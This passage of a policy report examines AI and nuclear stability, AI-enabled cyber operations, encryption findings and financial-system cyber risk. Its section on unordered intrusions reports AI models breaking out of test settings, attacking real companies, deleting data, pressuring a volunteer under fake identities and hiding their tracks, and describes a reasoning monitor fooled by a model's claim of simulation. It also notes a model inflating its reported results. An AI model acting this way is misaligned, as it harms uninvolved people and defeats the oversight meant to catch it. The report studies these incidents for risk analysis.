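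Test methods would be more valuable, and the crisis experiments suggest several. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the order of the answers and changing which country has to decide. Payne's and Touchent's results are reasons to vary deadlines and languages too. Jensen and colleagues tested American and Chinese models only in English, though Chinese officers would presumably work in Chinese. Since the scenarios are public, Chinese researchers could translate them, run them and publish the results without revealing anything about a military system. Each side would also need its own secret questions, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen.

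Safety standards would make good methods mandatory. Su and colleagues argue that principles such as reliability testing need to be backed by standards and oversight. A standard might require that every alert draw on more than one type of sensor, or that a system's owner repeat its tests after every update. Each state would apply the standard to its own systems.

Failure reports could describe the conditions in which a system went wrong without revealing its design. Anthropic, for example, has investigated incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and published the findings without releasing the models. Militaries are more secretive, and a rival could use a report of a recent failure to work out where to attack. They would take less risk by reporting faults they had already fixed.

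### A worked case: the warning classifier

Suppose a nuclear-armed state uses a neural network to sort the flashes its satellites detect into missile launches and everything else. A rival worries about false alarms. The owner could tell the rival:

1. that the network alerts officers and has no connection to launch orders
2. what types of conditions the owner tested it in
3. how many tests the owner ran in each, and how many false alarms occurred
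4. when officers must switch the network off, and how they check an alert against radar.

The owner would keep secret the network, its training data, and the satellites' orbits and sensitivity. It would also withhold the rate at which the network misses real launches, because an attacker could exploit it. The rival doesn't need this figure, because it mainly fears a false alarm. The numbers below are illustrative.

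| Test conditions | Tests | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate consistent with the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary days | 300,000 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sunlight reflecting off clouds | 6,000 | 0 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Some sensors disabled by a simulated cyber attack | 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |

The network made no errors in any row, but the last row provides little evidence. If a crisis disabled some sensors and the satellites then saw 20 flashes, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). The rival would learn that the owner has the least evidence about how the network performs when sensors fail, which is the situation that matters most. The rival could reasonably ask the owner to run more tests with failed sensors, or to promise that officers will disregard the network when sensors fail.

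Even this report would reveal something about the network's weaknesses. A network can avoid false alarms by ignoring faint flashes, so a very low false-alarm rate may be a sign that it misses some launches. If the table showed a condition in which the network often failed, someone could try to create that condition and provoke a false alarm. The owner could reveal less by rounding its figures and using broad categories, but the report would then be less reassuring to the rival.

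The larger weakness is that the rival cannot check the report. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside: the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that specialists on both sides could validate this physical measurement, and that AI has nothing comparable.

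The two states could partly solve this problem. Both could run an agreed set of tests on an unclassified stand-in for the real network, which would show that each knows how to test properly. The owner could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test plan in advance. If it later disclosed the plan, the rival could confirm that the owner had not dropped the tests that went badly. Neither step would prove that the network in the warning centre is the one the owner tested, so a careless state could still send the same reassuring report as a careful one.

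### Would better testing help the wrong side?

A military that distrusts an AI system may leave it switched off. If a rival teaches that military to test the system properly, its commanders may come to trust the system and use it. If the system hunts mobile missiles, this would hurt the rival, whose ability to retaliate depends on keeping its own missiles hidden. The help would also remove flaws that the rival might have exploited in a war.

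The effect of improving a rival's AI system depends on what the system does. A state is safer if its rival's warning system raises fewer false alarms, but it gains nothing comparable if its rival's targeting becomes more accurate. States could therefore share methods for preventing false alarms and unauthorised launches, while keeping what they know about finding targets secret.

Better testing could still make the rival more willing to use its warning system. Suppose, again for illustration, that an untested system has a 2% chance each year of a dangerous false alarm, that good testing cuts this to 0.5%, and that help with testing raises the rival's chance of using the system to 80%.

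| Chance that the rival uses the system without help | Yearly risk without help | Yearly risk with help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Helping a rival makes both sides safer if the rival is fairly likely to use the system anyway, but doubles the risk if it would probably have left the system off. The case for sharing therefore depends on judging the rival's plans, which governments keep secret. The case looks stronger for AI in the intelligence systems around nuclear command, where Shanahan considers its use almost certain, than for AI inside nuclear command itself.

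Sharing by function is also limited in practice because early warning and missile defence can use the same technology. The infrared satellites that warn of an attack can help guide missile defences, and a method for keeping a network reliable when sensors are damaged would work for both. The safest things to share are specific to false alarms, such as a list of natural events that look like missile launches or a rule that officers must confirm every alert with a second type of sensor.

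## Observed capabilities and incidents: what AI-enabled cyber operations already do

AI models can now take over a hardened simulated company network without human help. During 2026, several models also broke into real systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and in one case the developer took about seven months to find out. No public test covers a real nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, so assessments of the danger to nuclear command have to rely on what models have done to simulated networks, companies and open-source projects.

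### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures AI models' hacking ability by letting them attack simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

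AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to make, has stronger security controls, and lacks the weakness that its designers had planted in earlier networks for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

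| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on this network, so with 95% confidence its true success rate there is at least 78% (0.78¹² is about 0.05). The models also built and repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

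A real intruder would face more obstacles. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team could have noticed the intruder and cut it off. Models also do less well against some real products. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

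AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that, without human help, can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

All this bears more on the systems around nuclear command than on its core. Many of the companies that supply nuclear command with power and commercial communications run office networks like those AISI simulates. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulation of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial controls. By May, a model had completed a simulated attack on industrial controls, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. There is no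 public evidence of how a model would fare against the older, isolated equipment in the core of NC3.

That uncertainty can itself cause trouble. Officials who read that a model defeated a hardened network 12 times out of 12 may conclude that a rival's secret models are already inside their own networks, which is the kind of belief Acton worried about.

### State-linked groups and commercial models

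The first known uses of commercial models by state-linked hackers were modest. In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts linked to five groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had mostly wanted help with translation, research and code. One group, which Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence, had researched satellite communications and radar imaging. An American official could have taken this as interest in early-warning systems, though it could just as easily have been preparation for fighting in Ukraine.

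In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November.

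Each victim could see only its own intrusion. A government that learned of several at once could have read them as preparation for an attack, especially if it assumed that different units were responsible. Anthropic could see that one group was behind all of them because they ran through its service. In the earlier example of ten simultaneous intrusions, knowing this would keep the combined chance of an attack close to 1% instead of nearly 10%.

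Beijing would have little reason to accept an American company's attribution of the operation to a Chinese state group. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check the attribution, and sceptics asked why such a group would choose an American model when Chinese ones were available. There may be good answers, but a government trying to defuse a crisis would need to have them ready.

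Claude also exaggerated its success to the hackers, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. A spy agency that believed such reports might think it had access to a rival's network when it had none. Players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame trusted a cyber weapon too much even with an accurate briefing, so a false report from an AI agent could make a government even more confident.

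In November 2026 Google described an attack by Russian-speaking hackers as the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The attackers' tools worked on their own but gave up stealth for speed, leaving many traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The case is part of a wider pattern that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes as crossing "a significant threshold". The hackers' language does not show whether they had any connection to the Russian state, and a government already in a confrontation with Moscow might respond before finding out.

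Noisy intrusions are easier to detect but also easier to misread. Defenders who see an intruder moving quickly and clumsily through a network that supports nuclear forces may mistake it for an attacker who no longer cares about being caught because a war is about to start.

### How soon others will have these tools

Third parties can soon get the same abilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability (*Open-weight models*). The leading open-weight model on its measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, anyone could download a comparable model by about June 2027.

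That date is a projection. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it found in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that it could not predict from this estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Operators of old or specialised equipment often take months to approve an update, so they would stay exposed for longer.

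Downloadable models also remove a source of evidence. When hackers use a commercial service, the company running it may be able to see what they did and connect several intrusions to one account. When hackers run a model on their own computers, no company has such a record, and investigators would have to work from what they found on the victims' machines. If the model writes new tools for each job, investigators also have less reused code to compare.

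Investigators have often treated a long and complex intrusion as a sign of state involvement, because few organisations outside government could run one. That inference is becoming less reliable. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, reports Anthropic's view that one person can now do what once took a state. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has judged it highly likely that AI-enabled intrusion tools will spread to more state and non-state actors. A state that carried out an intrusion could then more plausibly blame criminals.

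### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In August CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and in September the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

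Anthropic has published the most detail, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers the three original cases and a fourth that Anthropic found later. In all four, the testers asked a model to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
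- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from different points, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

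The Opus 4.7 case would have been especially easy for a victim to misread, because the intruder would have appeared to move from espionage to sabotage. If the company had supplied parts for early-warning satellites, its government could have concluded that someone had studied the system in order to disable it.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If the victim's government had asked Washington about the intrusion in March, American officials could have honestly denied knowing about it. A channel for AI incidents, such as the one the United States and China announced in September 2026, can only pass on what the owner of the AI system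 knows.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a government had given a rival the July explanation during a crisis, it would have had to withdraw part of it a few weeks later, and a suspicious rival might have taken the correction as proof that the government had lied.

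Test records may still be the best evidence that an intrusion was an accident. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a victim could compare the record with its own logs. Faking a long record that matched those logs would be harder than issuing a denial, so an authentic one might lower a defender's suspicion. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 record and gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, broad access to investigate. A military that had been testing a secret hacking tool would be much less willing to do either, and a rival might want investigators from its own country.

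AISI had a similar incident but discovered it far sooner. According to its *Incident Report*, testers ran a security challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026 and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used several invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

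The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Disclosure within ten days of the first action is quick, but most of a nuclear crisis could take place in that time.

The incident would have looked to its target like the work of an intelligence service, because it involved false identities, an anonymity network and an attempt to cover its tracks. Anyone who successfully traced it would have been led to British government computers. If the target had been a Russian or Chinese defence supplier, Britain could have truthfully said that its safety institute was running a test, but that would have been hard to believe. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own four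 cases, which makes them somewhat easier to explain as accidents.

It isn't clear that newer models are less likely to do this. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But in September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Automated oversight may also miss some cases. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

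All of these models ran without the safeguards that companies put on public versions, and most were instructed to hack something. AISI stresses that the numbers are small and the conditions specific, so we cannot infer from them how common such behaviour would be elsewhere. Similar conditions would exist in a military hacking unit, which would also want agents that attack without refusing. Such a unit would be less likely than a company to tell the public when an agent behaved this way.

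### Earlier alarms and false trails

Governments and their officers have faced misleading evidence before, and some of the best-documented cases ended well. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

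Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and partly because ground radars had not confirmed the launches. An officer who finds an intruder in a command network cannot make either check, because a serious cyber attack has no expected size and no second sensor can detect what the intruder means to do next.

The 1983 alarm also left no doubt about who was supposed to be attacking, whereas the two disguised operations that Levite and colleagues describe obscured who was responsible. The first disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Forged metadata implicated North Korea, an easy suspect after a year of missile tests. Security researchers exposed the forgery within about a month, but US prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence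 officers until October 2020.

When Russian hackers hijacked the Iranian group's tools, the evidence pointing to Iran was misleading, even though the tools really were Iranian. In October 2019, British and American agencies explained what had happened. The British agency thought the Iranians almost certainly did not know about the hijacking. Iran therefore could not have cleared its name, much as Anthropic could not have explained the January intrusion before August.

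AI could make it easier for attackers to disguise who is behind an attack. A model can write in any major language and imitate another group's code, and an attacker could also hijack an AI agent that belongs to a third country. AI could also help investigators by comparing far more samples than people can.

### Encryption

Military networks and banks both rely on encryption to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. Submarine crews need to know that launch orders are authentic, and banks need to know that payment instructions are. If a government feared that a rival could forge such messages, it would have to doubt whether its own orders were authentic, as well as whether its secrets were safe.

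On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results in lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. This family of methods relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

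The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 256, a method that takes the cube of the size in steps needs 2²⁴, a quasi-polynomial method that takes the size raised to the power of its own base-2 logarithm needs 2⁶⁴, and an exponential method that doubles its steps with each unit of size needs 2²⁵⁶. These figures illustrate the growth rates and are not estimates for Claude's attack.

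A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that are designed to resist quantum computers. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency said on 3 December, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it remained confident in the standards.

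A second set of findings is more worrying because it concerns encryption already in use, and the details are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found. American officials then urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that these findings were separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

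Officials and researchers disagree about what should happen next. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

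A pause in research would give organisations time to replace weak encryption before more people learned how to break it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Closed models have only a short lead over downloadable ones in hacking, which gives her argument some support, although a lead in mathematical research may last longer.

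Beijing and Moscow also have reason for concern, because they know that American companies have found weaknesses and told the American government, but they don't know which systems are affected. An unpublished flaw in a rival's encryption would be the kind of secret advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay describe. To outsiders, the NSA's request could look like an attempt to keep that advantage for the United States. The public call to replace the encryption is evidence against this, since it also warns America's rivals to replace theirs. But a military cannot change the encryption on every radio, satellite and submarine at once, and until it has finished, its commanders may worry that a rival is reading their messages.

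## Finance: supervisors' assessments and the record of restraint

Banks buy much of the same software as the companies that AI models broke into during 2026, and they depend on one another far more than most companies do. Financial supervisors spent much of that year asking whether an attack could spread through those links and cause a crisis. If it could, states that rely on the financial system have a reason not to attack each other's banks, though not every state relies on it.

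### From a software flaw to a run on the banks

A single bank can lose its computers for a day without endangering the others. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argues that an attack would become systemic only if it hit several banks at once, or a supplier that many of them use, and did severe and prolonged damage. The crisis could then develop as follows:

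1. An attacker exploits a flaw in software or a cloud service that many banks share.
2. The affected banks can no longer send payments.
3. Banks that were expecting the money run short of liquidity, meaning cash or assets they can quickly turn into cash, and delay payments of their own.
4. Customers and investors cannot tell which banks are sound, so they withdraw money from any they suspect.
5. Banks sell assets in a hurry to raise cash. Prices fall, and everyone else who holds those assets loses money too.

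Shared technology makes the first step dangerous. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If their systems are independent, the chance that five or more have one in the same year is about 1 in 730,000. If all 20 rely on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail together is 1 in 100.

The third step can affect banks that have not been attacked. Suppose a bank starts the day with 20 in cash, expects to receive 100 and has to pay 105. It would normally finish with 15. If another bank that owes it 40 cannot send the money, it has only 80 to cover payments of 105. Unless it can borrow the missing 25, the banks it was due to pay will run short as well. A central bank can stop the shortfall from spreading by lending, provided that its own systems work and it can tell who owes what.

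No cyber attack has yet produced this whole sequence, but researchers have observed parts of it. Banco de España cites one study of a real attack on a technology supplier to banks, which disrupted payments and caused liquidity stress, and another that links cyber attacks on small banks to deposit withdrawals. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note, points to outages in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025. Technical faults caused both outages, which disrupted core markets.

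### Halted payments and false records

An attack that stops a payment system is obvious, and once engineers have repaired the system, banks can usually resume from the last good record. Corrupted data are harder to deal with. An attacker who quietly changes account balances may go unnoticed for weeks, while the bank copies the false figures into its backups. The bank then has to work out when its records were last correct and check every later transaction against other banks' records, which may also be wrong.

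The doubt can also affect many more customers than the damage does. If an attacker altered one account in every thousand at a bank with ten million customers, 10,000 balances would be wrong, but all ten million customers would have reason to worry about theirs. An attacker might be able to cause the same worry without altering any accounts, if it could persuade people that it had.

The British government plans for a worst-case scenario that combines the two. In the UK Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, a hostile state or criminal group attacks one piece of financial infrastructure, such as a payment or settlement system, and overwrites the data on its hard drives. The system is down for at least a week and partly down for a few more weeks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 edition of Britain's risk register, restoration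 could take years and lost confidence in account balances could lead to widespread withdrawals.

### The warnings that followed Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected partners. A month later, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argued that such models could expose many institutions at once because attackers can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The IMF said that few people had access to the most capable models and that the closed, specialised software banks use is harder to attack than open-source software, but it expected both protections to erode quickly.

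Adrian and colleagues agree that the main danger is scale. AI lets attackers use familiar methods faster, more often and against more targets, so a weakness that would once have affected one bank could affect many.

In Europe, the most formal warning came from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), adopted on 25 June and published on 7 July, focuses on the time defenders have lost. Software companies usually get 90 days to repair a newly found flaw before its discoverer makes it public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but models can now do it in minutes or hours.

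Banks need to test repairs before installing them, because an untested update can bring down a system. The ESRB fears that a surge in repairs will force banks to choose between staying exposed and testing less. As an illustration, suppose a bank can test and install ten critical repairs a week and the number arriving rises from seven to 14. After 13 weeks it has a backlog of 52. If it installs them all untested and each has a 2% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is about 65% (1 − 0.98⁵²). Faster discovery of flaws could therefore disrupt a bank even if nobody attacks it.

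On the same day as the warning, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the large banks it supervises directly for an action plan by 31 October. Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, made the request in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the banks' chief executives. Each plan had to cover faster repairs, better detection of intruders, and checks on suppliers, as well as longer-term work such as replacing obsolete systems and rehearsing recovery. Buch also told banks to fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 stress test. To free up staff, she postponed an annual questionnaire on computer risks from September 2026 to February 2027. The ECB planned to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

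The assessment with the widest audience went to the G20 group of large economies. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks. On 31 August, Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, called cyber risk the most immediate concern that frontier AI raises for finance. He told firms to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. This removes an intruder's software, but a bank would still need a trustworthy copy of its records.

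Bailey also wrote that many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). He wanted governments to make safe release a priority worldwide because the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, 2026). His request goes beyond the usual work of bank supervisors, who have no authority over AI companies.

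Bailey's October letter accompanied a set of reports for the G20. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists a final version of the FSB's "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. These practices cover only the firms' own use of AI, so a bank that followed all of them could still be the victim of a foreign state's cyber operation.

### Measurements and judgements

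The most useful data come from *A Mythos moment* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), published in July by four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. They were not writing on behalf of the BIS. Mythos Preview's lead, which had alarmed supervisors in April, lasted less than a month. *A Mythos moment* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on the British AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, succeeded 71.4% of the time.

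Aldasoro and colleagues also counted newly published software flaws rated at least nine out of ten for severity. The average rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25, and reached almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. The rise is too large to be chance, but they caution that the number of published flaws also depends on how much software exists and how many people are looking. An increase may even be a good sign if defenders found the flaws first.

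Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. The lower figure is the price of running a cheaper model through an attack of that length, and is not evidence that the model would succeed. The estimates were soon out of date. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a much harder network at a median cost of $168.

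| Claim | Basis | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models have become much better at hacking | Measured in repeated tests | None of the tests used a real bank |
| Researchers are publishing more critical flaws | Measured by the BIS economists | AI is only one possible cause |
| Attackers will gain more than defenders at first | Judgement of the ESRB and others | Depends on who gets the models and how fast banks repair flaws |
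| An attack could set off a crisis across the system | Judgement, supported by studies of smaller attacks | It has never happened |

The third claim matters most for policy and has good reasons behind it. A defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in, and banks have to test their changes, a step attackers can skip. But Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. The ESRB's longer study, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. It presents three hypothetical crisis scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

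The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that the board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The UK government's *The value of resilience* cites a Bank of England survey in which 82% of financial firms named cyber attacks among the five greatest risks to the financial system, up ten percentage points from 2024. The rating and the survey record opinions. They show that informed people are more worried, but they don't measure how likely an attack is.

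The supervisors' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. The IMF, BIS and ESRB publications all draw on Anthropic's account of Mythos or on tests by the AI Security Institute. The institutions also overlap. Olli Rehn, who praised the ESRB's warning in *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*, is both governor of the Bank of Finland and first vice-chair of the ESRB.

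Banco de España was calmer in spring 2026. It saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat and advised against alarmist readings, partly because the only information about Mythos then came from its developer. That reason no longer applies, because Mythos has since been independently tested. The bank's other argument still holds: a crisis requires severe and prolonged attacks on many institutions at once, and the ability to break into one network is not evidence that a model can carry out such attacks.

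### Who gets the strongest defensive models

Early access to frontier models is valuable to banks because they can find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to repair their software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. According to the ESRB, access went mainly to American institutions at first and then to institutions in a few other jurisdictions. Some EU institutions joined later, but not in every member state.

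In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers. According to DW, the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. By the end of August, Reuters was describing the limit to US nationals as having applied "at one point".

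Even a temporary cut-off gave foreign supervisors reason to worry about another. By then the ESRB had warned that the US or another state could use access to such models for coercion, or use the models themselves to put pressure on the EU's financial system. It expects the best-equipped countries to try to keep their lead. Banco de España argues that companies outside the US need access to Glasswing or something similar, and that Europe needs strong models of its own.

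Washington had reason to be cautious, because a foreign bank given a model for defence could pass it to a spy agency, or a thief could steal it from the bank. But unfixed software flaws abroad can also hurt American banks, which use the same software as foreign banks and have debts to and from them. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that each firm underinvests in finding flaws because much of the benefit goes to others that use the same code. Countries have the same incentive to leave the work to others.

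One way to reduce the friction would be to share repairs without sharing the model. An American company could search widely used banking software and send the results to the supplier, who would issue a repair to every customer, including Chinese banks. This would not help much with software a bank wrote for itself, since the bank would have to show its code to a foreign company. Foreign governments would also have to trust the company to report everything it found and not tell its own government first.

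The IMF warns that attackers may concentrate on places with weaker defences. Many developing economies have few specialists to run a defensive AI model, even if they get one, yet their banks may still be connected to shared payment networks.

### The proposal to leave financial data alone

The best-known proposal for restraint predates these models. In March 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed that states promise not to intentionally manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms, or knowingly support anyone who did. States would also promise to respond promptly when another state asked for help against such an attack coming from or passing through their territory.

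The proposal was deliberately narrow, and more specific than the general UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure. It left states free to spy on banks, which many do to follow terrorists' money or detect sanctions evasion, and focused on the form of attack that could most damage trust. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, states should find a promise easier to make when it rules out little that they want to do.

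The proposal had some precedent in American practice. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the United States had considered a cyber attack on Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but held back partly because it feared financial damage in the Middle East, Europe and the United States. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that governments should not use cyber operations to change the amounts in financial accounts.

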